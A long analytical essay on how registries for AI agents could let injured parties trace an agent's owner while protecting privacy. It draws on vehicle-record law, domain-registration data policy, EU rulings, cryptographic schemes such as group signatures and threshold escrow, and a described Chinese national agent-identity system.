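Suppose T-4821 orders 60 guidebooks from a bookshop for €900. Before accepting the order, the shop's software sends the agent's identifier to the registry and receives the public fields in a fraction of a second. It checks the signature on the order and confirms that the registration is active. Nobody at the registry reviews the query or asks for a reason. The shop learns that somebody is answerable for the order, but it doesn't learn who that person is.

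The books arrive, but the owner doesn't pay for them. The shop's lawyer writes through the relay and gets no reply for two weeks, so she asks the registry for the owner's name and address. She identifies herself and sends the shop's authorisation, the signed order, the unpaid invoice and the legal basis of the claim. The registry can check the signature itself, which shows that someone with T-4821's secret key placed the order. A domain registrar usually has no comparable test and may have to rely on screenshots and the requester's word. The signature doesn't show that the books arrived or that the bill is unpaid, but a court can decide that later. The registry gives the lawyer the name and legal address of whoever owned T-4821 on the day of the order. She doesn't need the manager's phone number or the identity evidence.

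Eleven more shops then report the same agent, and the police suspect fraud. An officer with a verified account sends the registry the agent's identifier and a case number, and cites the law that permits the request. The police may need more of the record than the lawyer did, because earlier owners could be witnesses and the identity evidence may show that someone registered with stolen papers.

Each of these queries starts from one identifier and something its agent did. A search that starts from a person, such as a request for every agent a particular journalist has registered, is far more intrusive because it can reveal agents that nobody has complained about. A registry could refuse such searches unless a court orders them.

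### Vehicle plates and the fourteen permitted uses

In 1989, a man obsessed with the actress Rebecca Schaeffer hired a private detective, who got her home address through California's motor vehicle department. The man went there and killed her. Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 (in Title 18 of the United States Code), which forbids state motor vehicle departments to give out personal information from their records, except for fourteen permitted uses.

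Several of these permitted uses would suit an agent registry. One covers lawsuits, including investigation before a lawsuit starts, so someone whose parked car was hit can find out who owns the other car without suing first. It also covers delivering court papers and enforcing judgments. Another use lets insurers investigate claims. A business may also use the records to correct false details that a customer gave it, but only to prevent fraud, recover a debt or pursue another legal remedy.

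Other uses are too broad to copy. Any government agency may get the records "in carrying out its functions", without having to suspect a crime or go to court. Licensed private investigators still qualify if their purpose is on the list, even though an investigator found Schaeffer's address. Most recipients may resell the data for another permitted use if they keep records of the buyers for five years. In 2019, the news site Motherboard obtained a document showing that California's department took in about $50 million a year from supplying drivers' information.

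The act relies heavily on punishing misuse afterwards. It is illegal to lie to get a record, and owners can sue for at least $2,500 if someone misuses their data. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled five to four against lawyers who had used the act's lawsuit exception to get South Carolina car buyers' details and then written to them looking for clients. But owners can sue only if they find out about the misuse, and the act doesn't require departments to tell them about permitted requests. It only allows departments to forward requests that fall outside the list of permitted uses, so that the owner can agree or refuse.

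Cameras that read plates are a separate problem, since they can follow a car without anyone looking up its owner.

### How domain owners' names became private

Domain names are a closer precedent, and the companies that register them may end up registering agents too. According to Tucows, a large registrar, the industry met in Manchester in April 2026 and discussed an open standard for identifying AI agents.

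Until 2018, anyone could look up a domain owner's name and contact details through a service called WHOIS. Moynihan (2024), in *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2*, describes how police used it to investigate crime and companies used it to protect their brands, while privacy advocates and regulators objected to publishing everybody's details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, only eight days after ICANN adopted emergency rules, and registrars around the world began to remove personal data from public view. A permanent policy didn't take full effect until August 2025.

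Under that policy, registrars still collect the owner's name, address, phone number and email address. They publish the domain, its status and dates, the registrar's name and a contact for reporting abuse. They must hide the owner's name, street address, postcode and phone number when privacy law requires it, and may hide them in other cases if they have a "commercially reasonable purpose". They don't have to check whether the owner is a person or a company, so a large company's details can be hidden too, although any owner can agree to have them published.

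In January 2025, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) replaced WHOIS as the lookup protocol for most domain endings. WHOIS returned plain text in varying formats, while RDAP returns labelled fields that software can read reliably. RDAP can also show more fields to users who log in, so an agent registry could serve the bookshop and the police through one system. The registry would still need rules on who can see more.

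### ICANN's request service

People who want hidden domain data have to ask the registrar for it. In November 2023, ICANN launched a two-year pilot of the Registration Data Request Service (RDRS), which passes requests to participating registrars through a standard form. ICANN (2026) reported that users looked up more than 40,400 domain names and submitted over 3,700 requests. Registrars approved 26% and denied 55%. In the remaining 19% of cases, they disclosed part of the data or the data was already public.

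The 26% is hard to interpret because many requests were probably unsuitable. Tucows left the pilot in early 2025, and *RDRS may not be dead* (Murphy, 2025) reported its complaint that the service made denial rates look artificially high. Tucows' *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)* says that misdirected requests filled the queue and distorted the figures. Tucows' own request service received 118 requests in the first three months of 2026. The company disclosed data for 80% of them, a rate it attributes to better-informed requesters. Its fee of at least $3,000 a year for regular commercial users may also discourage weak requests. The two rates come from different groups of requesters, so neither shows how often a person with a good claim gets a name.

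Participation was voluntary. The service covered 60% of domains under the endings that ICANN oversees at its peak, and 46% by the end. Many people also register domains through a proxy service, which appears as the owner in their place. The GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for endings such as .com, noted in its *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025) that no rule requires registrars to disclose the customer behind a proxy. An agent registry would have the same problem with an AI company that registered on behalf of its users, but it could require the company to answer requests on the registry's terms.

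Reviewing requests is expensive. Murphy calculated that the pilot's first year cost ICANN about $300 per request in running costs alone. With half of the development costs included, each successful request cost about $3,200. An agent registry might receive many more requests. If one in 10,000 of its ten million agents led to a request each month, it would receive 1,000 a month, more than six times the pilot's average. At $300 each, reviewing them would cost $300,000 a month, although better software and the signature check could reduce that.

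ICANN has extended the service until November 2027 while it works on a permanent system. In March 2026, its board declined to adopt 18 recommendations for that system. In *GNSO Expedited Policy Development Process (EPDP) Phase 2 Final Report*, board chair Tripti Sinha (2026) asked for revised recommendations that would make participation compulsory, clarify how to request proxy customers' data and provide for verifying police officers' identities. The GNSO expects proposals by February 2027, almost nine years after the names disappeared from WHOIS.

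### Article 28 of NIS2

European law has stricter disclosure requirements. Article 28 of the EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, requires domain registries and registrars to verify owners' details and publish any data that isn't personal. They must also give personal data to "legitimate access seekers" who make a lawful request and give reasons for it. The preamble defines these as any person or organisation making a request under EU or national law, so a harmed individual could qualify, not just the police. It also says access should be free, which is hard to reconcile with a fee like Tucows's.

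Article 28 requires a registrar to reply to a request within 72 hours, whereas ICANN's policy allows two business days to acknowledge a request and normally another 30 days to answer it. But the reply can be a refusal, and Article 28 doesn't define what makes a request sufficiently supported.

EU directives work through national laws, and only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania had passed theirs by the October 2024 deadline. The laws also differ. According to Moynihan, Belgium added a 24-hour limit for emergencies and gave its intelligence services and tax authorities, among others, the right to ask for personal data. Agent registries could choose to operate in countries with looser enforcement, as Moynihan warns companies may do.

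### The 2022 ruling on company owners

The EU has already tried making owners' names public for companies. A 2018 directive against money laundering required member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Luxembourg's register included their names, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake in the company. One businessman objected that publication put him at risk of kidnapping because he often travelled to dangerous countries.

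On 22 November 2022, the EU Court of Justice struck down the general public's access to registers of companies' beneficial owners, but allowed the registers themselves to continue. The judges objected that an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's wealth and investments, and that the owner could hardly defend themselves against abuse once strangers had copied the data. The European Commission had argued that it was difficult to define who had a legitimate interest in the data, but the court replied that this didn't justify opening it to everyone.

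The ruling supports keeping individual owners out of a public register of agents, at least in Europe. A person's agents might reveal more than their shareholdings do, since they could have one for dating and another for medical appointments. But closing a register makes investigations harder. In 2021, Le Monde and other news organisations copied Luxembourg's open register and used it to find criminals and politicians' relatives behind companies there. Journalists can't discover such patterns if they have to justify looking up each name separately. A researcher who suspected that one person ran 5,000 spam agents would face the same difficulty, though the registry could look for such clusters itself and publish totals.

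The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in seeing a company's ownership records, as do people who may do business with the company. A 2024 directive sets out how they can get access, and registers normally have 12 working days to answer a request.

### Rules for opening an owner record

These systems suggest that anyone with a plausible legal claim should be able to ask for an owner's record, including people without a lawyer. Police requests need extra care because many come from abroad. India, Costa Rica, Spain, Germany and France account for 55% of the police requests that Tucows receives, and Tucows counts only Germany among them as local. An agent registry would have to decide how to handle a foreign government that says it is investigating fraud but might be looking for a dissident. It could send such requests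 through the courts of the country where the registry is based.

The evidence a registry requires before naming an agent's owner should depend on the claim. For the unpaid books, a signed order and an invoice are probably enough. But someone criticised in an insulting essay may want to intimidate the author rather than win a lawsuit, so a registry could require a court order before naming the owner of an agent that has only published something. Shambaugh might have waited longer for a name under that rule, but it would also slow down a company trying to unmask a whistleblower.

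In May 2026, ICANN added a procedure for urgent requests to its policy. Registrars would have to answer within 24 hours, or 72 in exceptional circumstances, if a request concerned a threat to life, serious injury, critical infrastructure or child exploitation. The procedure won't apply until ICANN can verify that requesters are genuine authorities. The delay is frustrating but understandable, because in 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who posed as police and sent forged emergency requests, as Bloomberg later reported. Urgent requests may also be rare enough to handle carefully, since Tucows received none in the first quarter of 2026.

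ICANN's policy doesn't require registrars to tell the owner about a request for their data, so a registrar may weigh the owner's rights against the requester's interest without hearing from the owner. For an ordinary civil claim, an agent registry could notify the owner and allow a week for objections. This would give a dishonest owner time to move money, but the registry would already have their name on file. If notice would damage an investigation, the police could ask the registry to delay it until a set date, after which the registry would have to tell the owner. Notice can also endanger the requester, so the EU's 2024 directive protects the identities of journalists and campaigners when an owner asks who has looked at their record.

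A registrar that refuses a request has to explain why, and the policy provides no appeal. Requesters can complain to ICANN, but few do so successfully. ICANN's *Enforcement of Registration Data Policy* (2026) reports 77 complaints between September 2025 and March 2026. ICANN closed 47 as out of scope, often for lack of evidence, and investigated registrars over 26. ICANN's Business Constituency, which represents business users, wants more specific reasons so that these users can correct their requests (BC, 2025). An agent registry could let both sides appeal to an independent reviewer. It should wait for the outcome before disclosing a name, because it can still grant a wrongly refused request later but can't undo a disclosure.

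Private records also need more thorough checks, because the public can't spot a fake address in them. Even when WHOIS records were public, a 2010 study for ICANN by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that only 23% of those it sampled were fully accurate. NIS2 requires verification, but its preamble specifically asks registrars to confirm only one means of contact. A registry that promises recourse should check the owner's legal name at registration and test the address again at each renewal.

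The owner record also has to last long enough to support a legal claim. ICANN requires registrars to keep certain data for at least 15 months after a domain changes owner or moves to another registrar, while Croatia's law requires 25 years after the owner's rights end. In England, people usually have six years to sue over a broken contract. An agent registry could keep each owner record for about six years after the agent stops operating and then delete it.

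### Companies and individuals

The travel firm has a much weaker claim to secrecy than a hobbyist. Its name isn't personal data under the GDPR, and it doesn't face a person's risk of being stalked at home. Since 2000, EU law has required online businesses to disclose their name and address to customers. The preamble to NIS2 similarly calls for publishing at least the name and phone number of a company that registers a domain. In the presentation *NIS2*, Finn Petersen (2024), chair of an EU group working on the rules, said that this included company names that contain a person's name.

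People who run companies also have to accept some publicity. In 2017, the EU Court of Justice ruled against Salvatore Manni, an Italian builder who wanted the public company register to stop linking him to an earlier company that had gone bankrupt. The court said that people who trade through a limited liability company can generally expect the register to name them, though it allowed for exceptions in special cases. The 2022 ruling gives beneficial owners more protection, so a register of agents could name the travel firm without naming its shareholders.

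A company may still have a good reason to keep its name private. If it sends an agent to compare suppliers' prices, a supplier that recognised the name might quote a higher price. A charity that runs a women's refuge could endanger residents if its agent revealed where it bought food. The registry could therefore publish organisations' names by default and let them apply for confidentiality. Individuals' names would be confidential unless they chose to publish them.

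Dishonest companies would try to register as individuals, so the registry would have to check who was running the agent. Sole traders would be harder to classify, because a plumber may trade under her own name and use her home as her business address. The registry could publish her trading name and keep her address private.

If company names had been public, the bookshop would have known from the start that it was selling to Example Travel Ltd. It could have looked up the firm's address in the company register, and its lawyer wouldn't have needed to ask the agent registry for anything.

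## Methods for hiding the owner from everyone except a lawful inquirer

Rules for opening an owner record protect people only if the registry can enforce them, and a registry that keeps every name in one database can leak them all at once. In July 2011, when South Korean law required large websites to verify their users' identities, hackers copied the details of about 35 million users of two South Korean sites, Nate and Cyworld. Insiders can also misuse their access. Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter, looked up the contact details of Saudi Arabia's critics in return for money and a luxury watch, and a US jury convicted him in 2022. A government may also demand access to everyone's data to reach one person. In 2013, US investigators who wanted Edward Snowden's emails obtained an order for the key that protected all of the roughly 400,000 customers of his email provider, Lavabit. Lavabit's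 owner handed over the key and shut the service down.

Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Most of their designs split the power to reveal a name among several organisations, and some remove it.

### Group signatures

In *Group Signatures* (1991), David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst gave the example of an office printer that belongs to one department. The printer has to verify that a user works there without identifying her. If someone prints far too much, though, the director has to be able to find out who it was and send them a bill.

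With agents, the group could be everyone who has registered one. Suppose Leo, a hobbyist, runs an agent that books him a hotel room. In most modern versions of the scheme, the process is:

1. An issuer checks Leo's passport, enters him as member 58 and gives his agent a signed membership certificate.
2. The agent signs the booking. It also encrypts the number 58 so that only an organisation called the opener can read it, and attaches a proof that the hidden number comes from a valid certificate.
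3. The hotel checks the signature and the proof. It learns that a registered agent made the booking, but not which one.
4. If Leo doesn't pay, the opener decrypts the number and the issuer looks up member 58.

The proof in step 2 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Leo can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Leo says whether she swapped them. They repeat this ten times. If the balls were identical, Leo would have to guess, and his chance of being right every time would be 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers therefore convince her that the colours differ without telling her which ball is red.

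The opener and the issuer must work together to reveal Leo's name, which protects him only if they are separate organisations. If one company does both jobs, a thief who copies its files can identify the member behind any signature, including old ones. A dishonest opener might also blame the wrong member, so later schemes make the opener prove that it decrypted the number correctly.

Early group signatures were impractical for large groups because the keys or signatures grew with the membership. In 2004, Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham published a scheme whose signatures are under 200 bytes regardless of the group's size. Revoking a certificate is still awkward. The registry can't just announce that it has cancelled member 58, because the hotel never sees that number. Leo's agent might instead have to prove each time that its certificate hasn't been cancelled. A registry could avoid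 this by giving each agent a public identifier such as T-4821 and encrypting only the owner's name, but the hotel could then recognise the agent on every visit.

### Identity escrow and anonymous credentials

Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank described a closely related method in *Identity Escrow* (1998). Leo's agent gives the hotel his encrypted identity and a proof that a third party, the escrow holder, can decrypt it. The escrow holder takes no part until somebody needs the name, so it can't keep a list of the hotels Leo visits, and his agent can still book rooms when the escrow holder's computers are down.

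A live proof, like the exchange with the coloured balls, would convince the hotel, but a recording of it wouldn't convince a judge, because the hotel could have faked the recording. For recourse, the hotel needs proof it can keep and show to others, such as a group signature.

In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical system of anonymous credentials in which tracing is optional. Leo uses a different pseudonym with every organisation, but he can still prove to one organisation that another has given him a credential. Suppose his agent wants to hire a car for him:

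1. The licensing office, which knows Leo's name, signs a credential stating that he can drive.
2. The agent proves to the hire company that its owner has such a credential. The company doesn't see Leo's name, his licence number or even the office's signature, so it can't match its records with the office's.
3. The company may also require Leo's encrypted identity, with a condition attached, such as the car not coming back by Friday.
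4. If the car disappears, the company takes its evidence to a revocation manager, who decrypts the identity.

If the company skips step 3, nobody can trace Leo through the credential. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya pointed out that several organisations could share the revocation manager's job, so Leo wouldn't have to trust just one.

They also wanted to stop people from lending their credentials. In one version, anyone who lends one credential hands over all the others too. This might deter a student from selling an agent registration to a scammer for $200, but it also makes it harder for honest owners to delegate to their agents. Leo's agent needs proof that he can drive, but he probably doesn't want to give it his medical credentials. He would have to issue it a narrower permission, like Maya's for the printer.

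Some researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for credentials for agents on devices such as sensors, where an ordinary login could reveal an agent's location or let others link its sessions.

### Three of five key-holders

In all of these systems, the opener's key is an attractive target for thieves. Threshold escrow divides the key into shares so that opening an owner record requires, for example, any three of five key-holders.

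Suppose the key is 42. Under a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, a computer picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and forms the expression 42 + 5x + 3x². It gives each key-holder the value for a different x:

- The court (x = 1) gets 50.
- The data protection authority (x = 2) gets 64.
- The registry (x = 3) gets 84.
- The bar association (x = 4) gets 110.
- A consumer organisation (x = 5) gets 142.

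The first three holders can recover the key, because 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. The last three can too, with different multipliers, because 10 × 84 − 15 × 110 + 6 × 142 = 42. The court and the data protection authority can't recover it by themselves. They would get 42 if the registry's share were 84 and 43 if it were 85, and they can't tell which is right. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division, as in the RSA example, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

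Putting the key back together would be risky, since whoever saw it could open every other record. The key-holders can avoid this by each doing part of the decryption. Suppose Leo's record contains a number c, and the registry has hidden his name by multiplying it (as a number) by c⁴². The first three key-holders send c⁵⁰, c⁶⁴ and c⁸⁴, and the registry combines them:

(c⁵⁰)³ × c⁸⁴ ÷ (c⁶⁴)³ = c⁴²

Dividing by c⁴² gives Leo's name. Nobody learns that the key is 42, and c⁴² can't decrypt other records because they have a different c. The key-holders can also create their shares of the key together at the start, so no single computer ever holds the whole key.

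The threshold has to balance the risk of abuse against the risk of delay. Suppose each key-holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable when a lawful request arrives.

| Key-holders needed | Chance that corrupt key-holders can open a record | Chance that a lawful request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
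| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five key-holders to open a record does well on both counts, but the calculation assumes that the key-holders fail independently. If one government can order all five to cooperate, dividing the key gives little protection against that government. Moving two key-holders abroad wouldn't be enough, because the three at home could still open the record. Moving three abroad would be enough, but those three could also block a reasonable court order.

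### Personhood credentials

Some credentials deliberately leave out tracing. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person at most one. The holder would prove this to an issuer once, and their phone would then create a separate pseudonym for each service. A hotel would see the same pseudonym every time, but it couldn't match it with the holder's pseudonym at a bookshop, even with the issuer's help.

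Leo could use such a credential to show that his agent acts for a real person. If he didn't pay, the hotel could ban his pseudonym, and he would need a credential from another issuer to return under a new pseudonym. But neither the hotel nor a court could learn his name from the credential, because nobody holds a key that reveals it. That may be acceptable to a hotel that takes payment in advance, but one that lets strangers book thirty rooms on credit would also need an escrowed name or a deposit.

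### The Chinese national system

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that divides the owner record between two government bodies. No company sees the owner's name in this system, whereas many commercial products tie each agent to a named person whom the company running the product can see. The paper appeared in July, before the system's planned launch.

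| Organisation | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The owner's identity and a reference number |
| State Information Center, attached to the state planning agency | The same reference number, and the agent's identifier and public key |
| China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain | The agent's network address and public key |
| Services that the agent uses | The agent's identifier and proofs of its requests |

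Suppose Leo lives in China and wants to register a shopping agent:

1. He opens the State Information Center's app, which sends him to the ministry's identity service for a face check.
2. The ministry gives the Center a reference number, say R-77, but not his name. It gives any other organisation a different number for him.
3. Leo installs the Center's connector, a program that runs on his own computer. The agent creates a key pair, and the Center registers the public key.
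4. The Center issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified person. CNNIC gives the agent an identifier that looks like an email address.
5. When the agent contacts a shop that requires accountability, the connector makes a new proof from the credential. The shop checks the proof and keeps it.

If the agent cheats the shop, a court or law-enforcement authority orders the Center to supply the reference number behind the agent. It then orders the ministry to supply the name behind R-77. Neither body learns that Leo owns the agent, and only the authority that asked them both can put the two answers together. (For companies, a business registration service takes the ministry's place.)

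He and colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding". To match names to agents from the records alone, a thief would have to copy both the ministry's file of names and the Center's file of agents. This is safer than a single database, but the Center's file still poses a risk because all of Leo's agents share R-77. If one of them reveals who he is, for instance by booking his family's appointments, anyone with the file can find all the others. Giving each agent a separate reference would prevent this, but it would make it harder to cancel all of one person's agents.

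Sub-agents that share a connector also share their parent's key, so the shop can't tell which of them placed an order.

### Seven parties in the threat model

A threat model lists the people a system has to deal with and what they might try. The one in He et al. lists six adversaries and, unusually, a victim.

| Party | What happens |
|---|---|
| A curious service | It sees the agent's identifier but not the owner |
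| Several services working together | They can combine their records of one agent, which may give the owner away |
| Someone watching network traffic | The model doesn't cover this |
| An owner who misuses an agent | An authority can trace acts that carry a proof or signature |
| A scammer who pays someone else to register | The trace leads to the wrong person |
| A tracing authority that exceeds its powers | It fails with one government body and succeeds with both |
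| A person harmed by an agent | They can't get the name themselves and need an authority to start a trace |

The model also leaves out hacked computers and collusion between the tracing authority and a company. Its most important assumption is that the ministry and the Center won't combine their files outside the legal process.

In this system, nothing technical stops an official from obeying an improper order, whereas one corrupt key-holder in a threshold system can't produce the missing shares. He and colleagues say that the separation is institutional and not cryptographic, and that a threshold design would resist abuse better. They also accept that the Chinese state can lawfully compel both bodies. They used the split because the ministry's identity service already returned anonymous reference numbers, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding that service.

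The separation may be even weaker in criminal cases because the ministry runs China's police. When the police investigate an agent, only one of the two bodies whose cooperation they need is outside the ministry.

He and colleagues argue that two orders leave two sets of records, which makes abuse easier to detect. But each body logs only its own step, and nobody can currently compare the logs, because anyone who did could also identify owners. Neither body tells the owner about a trace.

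The Center can also use the reference number to cut off all of a person's agents without knowing who the person is. Government agencies have to request this formally, but the paper leaves open which agencies may do so and whether the owner can appeal.

Insiders wrote the paper. The first author, Yifan He, is chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped build the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that runs it. The others work for the State Information Center, CNNIC and the business registration service. They all disclose these ties and are unusually frank about the system's faults, but outsiders can't inspect or reproduce the system. They give no figures from actual use but promise to report later how many agents people register, how much misuse occurs and how often authorities trace an owner, though the government may withhold some of the numbers.

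### The launch and the November rules

He and colleagues expected a public launch between July and September 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. The security company Socket lists a public connector with matching functions, *realagent-mcp*, in its catalogue of software packages. The entry describes a tool that links agents to real names and creates proofs. The package had 108 downloads a week. The entry calls it the "Guoxin" agent service, which may or may not refer to the State Information Center.

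In the autumn, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform for agents that combines DNS, certificates and a transparency log, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from October. It appears to be a different system, closer to the Agent Name Service than to a divided owner record. China is also writing national standards for connecting agents, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology discusses in *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026).

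The ministry's identity service is running. It opened on 15 July 2025 as an officially voluntary scheme and has drawn criticism over privacy, according to The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns*.

In November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and ten other bodies issued rules that give this service a wider role. The rules, reproduced in 中国网's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026), cover "distributed" digital identities, which people hold themselves and can use across many services. Registration is voluntary, and the police check individuals through channels such as the national identity service. Users can issue credentials that authorise someone else to handle business for them, which might suit permissions like Maya's.

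Article 34 encourages using these identities to identify agents, but it imposes no duty and doesn't specify who may trace an agent. The government added it after June; the application chapter of the draft in 中国网's *促进分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定公开征求意见* (2026) had no article on agents. The draft also stated that users could disclose only selected information. The matching article in the final rules omits that phrase, although users still decide whether to show a credential.

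The rules officially back agent identities but don't make them compulsory. The lack of compulsion may matter less over time because, as He and colleagues point out, the pressure to register grows as more services demand proof.

### A test for choosing a design

He and colleagues also propose a way to choose among user-held, state-held and threshold designs, based on the proportionality test that courts use for limits on rights. A court checks whether a measure has a proper purpose, whether it works, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm.

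In one proposal, the choice of method depends first on whether the owner has more reason to fear companies or the state. If it is companies, the proposal recommends a state-held record, because companies never receive the name. If it is the state, it recommends user-held credentials. The choice can also change depending on how serious the legal consequences of the agent's actions are and whether courts really restrain the authority that does the tracing. If courts don't, the recommendation is "do not deploy escrow here".

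With user-held credentials, an owner can refuse to reveal anything after causing harm, and a busy agent can't ask its owner about each of a thousand decisions. Issuers may also be able to track users. EU law forbids this for issuers of its planned digital identity wallets, but the current formats repeat the same issuer signature each time someone shows a credential, so an issuer that saw the signature could recognise it. The connector in Socket's catalogue uses one of these formats.

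The test is harder to apply to a whole country than to one owner, because people who use the same national system worry about different things. Leo, who sells handmade chairs, may worry mostly about platforms exploiting his data, while a journalist whose agent collects documents about officials worries about the state. A country could reasonably offer both designs and require escrow only for agents that spend money or sign contracts.

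Its starting question also never leads to a threshold design, although He and colleagues concede that this is the best protection against abuse. Proportionality normally requires a less intrusive method if it would work as well. He and colleagues object that the keys would be hard to manage nationally, that lawful traces would fail if too few key-holders responded, and that the state would probably appoint the key-holders anyway. The last objection is the most serious, but a judge or a bar association may refuse an improper request even if the government chose them, and refusals from three of five key-holders would block it.

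He et al. don't judge whether Chinese courts restrain the tracing authority, which they say is a legal question beyond their expertise. The condition they treat as decisive is therefore unresolved for the only system they describe.

They predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, unless a request meets the refusing country's own standards, and that the market for agents will therefore split between the two groups. They propose to test this against the pattern of future recognition agreements between countries. That pattern would be weak evidence, since trade disputes and rival technical standards could produce much the same split.

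### The key-escrow objection

Many security experts oppose any built-in power of this kind, even if a government divides it carefully. Their case comes from a long dispute over encryption. In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators listen in. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, much as two bodies hold the Chinese owner record. A year later, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the arrangement by forging a 16-bit checksum. A computer could try its 65,536 possible values until one worked. The caller would keep the strong encryption, and investigators would be unable to listen in. The government abandoned the chip within a few years.

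*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), by Hal Abelson and ten co-authors, argued that a system for giving investigators quick, secret access to keys would be expensive and insecure, because so many agencies, companies and employees would have to handle the keys correctly. Abelson and a larger group wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) when governments again wanted access to encrypted messages. One of their examples was Vodafone Greece, where intruders in 2004 and 2005 took over equipment meant for lawful wiretaps and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, Chinese hackers broke into US phone companies and copied information that investigators had requested under court orders.

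An owner record is less dangerous than a store of encryption keys. The registry doesn't need the agent's secret key, so a thief who steals the record can't read the agent's messages or forge its transactions. But unlike a stolen key, which the agent's operator can replace in minutes, the owner's name can't be replaced once it is public.

He and colleagues divide the experts' case into three arguments and reply to each:

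- Escrow creates one very attractive target. They say the split fully answers this, because half of the record is useless without the other half. That is too strong, since an agent's behaviour can reveal its owner and the Center's file then leads to the rest of that person's agents.
- Escrow makes systems more complicated and so easier to break. They say the split partly answers this by relying on separate institutions and established technology. A threshold design would have more parts that could fail.
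- Once a tracing system exists, governments will want to use it for more things. They accept that no technical design answers this.

One argument for traceability is that an agent nobody can ever trace gives its owner immunity. This is persuasive for agents that make contracts, though a new registry adds less for shopping agents, because banks already have to know their customers and a court can often reach the owner through the payment. A registry would add more where no money changes hands, as in the attack on Shambaugh, but those are also the cases in which tracing could expose a whistleblower.

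To keep tracing from gradually spreading, He and colleagues recommend an independent supervisor with real powers, regular publication of the number of traces, and legal authority that expires unless lawmakers renew it. A supervisor that could compare both bodies' logs might catch improper traces. But it could also identify owners, so it would need the same restraints as the authority it supervises.

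## How a stable identifier can track the people behind agents

Splitting or encrypting the owner record protects the name held by the registry, but not the logs that services keep. If every service logs the same identifier for an agent, anyone who obtains several of those logs can combine them and may be able to identify the owner without asking the registry. The ability to tell that two actions came from the same agent or person is called linkability.

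### One identifier in four logs

Suppose Nora, a teacher in Bristol who has multiple sclerosis, wants to move to Edinburgh. Her agent has the identifier T-6350 and deals with four services in one week.

| Service | What its log contains |
|---|---|
| Airline | Nora Webb; Bristol to Edinburgh and back on 12 March; wheelchair assistance |
| Clinic | Nora Webb; neurology appointment moved from 12 to 19 March |
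| Recruiter | Bristol teacher, no name yet; can visit Edinburgh schools on 12 March; needs step-free access; current school must not find out |
| Landlord | No name yet; step-free flat in Edinburgh from August; at most £1,100 a month |

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, offer a formal way to describe what happens when someone combines these logs. They call each setting in which an agent has an identity a domain. The agent's partial identity is the set of attributes, with their values, that one domain has for it. If each service is a domain, the landlord's partial identity for Nora's agent is:

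P(landlord) = {(identifier, T-6350), (city, Edinburgh), (access, step-free), (top rent, £1,100)}

The total identity collects the partial identities from every domain and labels each one:

Total(T-6350) = {(airline, P(airline)), (clinic, P(clinic)), (recruiter, P(recruiter)), (landlord, P(landlord))}

An agent can choose which attributes to show a service, but in this model it must always show its identifier. Hiding the rent limit from the recruiter therefore doesn't stop anyone from matching the recruiter's log with the landlord's. A data broker who bought all four logs could sort them by identifier and assemble the total identity in seconds. Since the airline's entry contains Nora's name, the broker would know that Nora Webb is ill, is looking for another job and can pay £1,100 in rent.

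Ramil and colleagues consider the total identity useful because it gives a consistent picture of an agent that works in several places. It may be useful for a company's trading agent, but for a personal agent the same picture describes its owner's life.

### A different pseudonym for each service

Now suppose the registry gives Nora 100 pseudonyms in advance, each with its own key pair and certificate. Her agent uses A-19 with the airline, C-83 with the clinic, R-07 with the recruiter and L-55 with the landlord. The broker can still match the airline's log with the clinic's, because both contain her name. But it can no longer connect either log with her job search or her new flat by sorting by identifier.

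The landlord still has recourse if Nora signs a lease and doesn't pay. He can ask the registry who owns L-55, and the registry will find that number in her owner record. The registry doesn't have to know in advance which service sees which pseudonym, as long as the agent presents a recent registration proof itself, so that the landlord doesn't have to query the registry. Anonymous credentials could also hide the list of pseudonyms from the registry. If a public log listed all 100 pseudonyms at the same moment, observers could probably tell that they belong to one person, so the registry would need to mix them with other people's.

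Pseudonyms make it harder for services to warn each other, since a landlord who meets L-56 can't connect it to a complaint about L-55. He et al. concede a similar weakness in the Chinese system, where a platform can ban an agent but can't stop its owner from returning with a new one.

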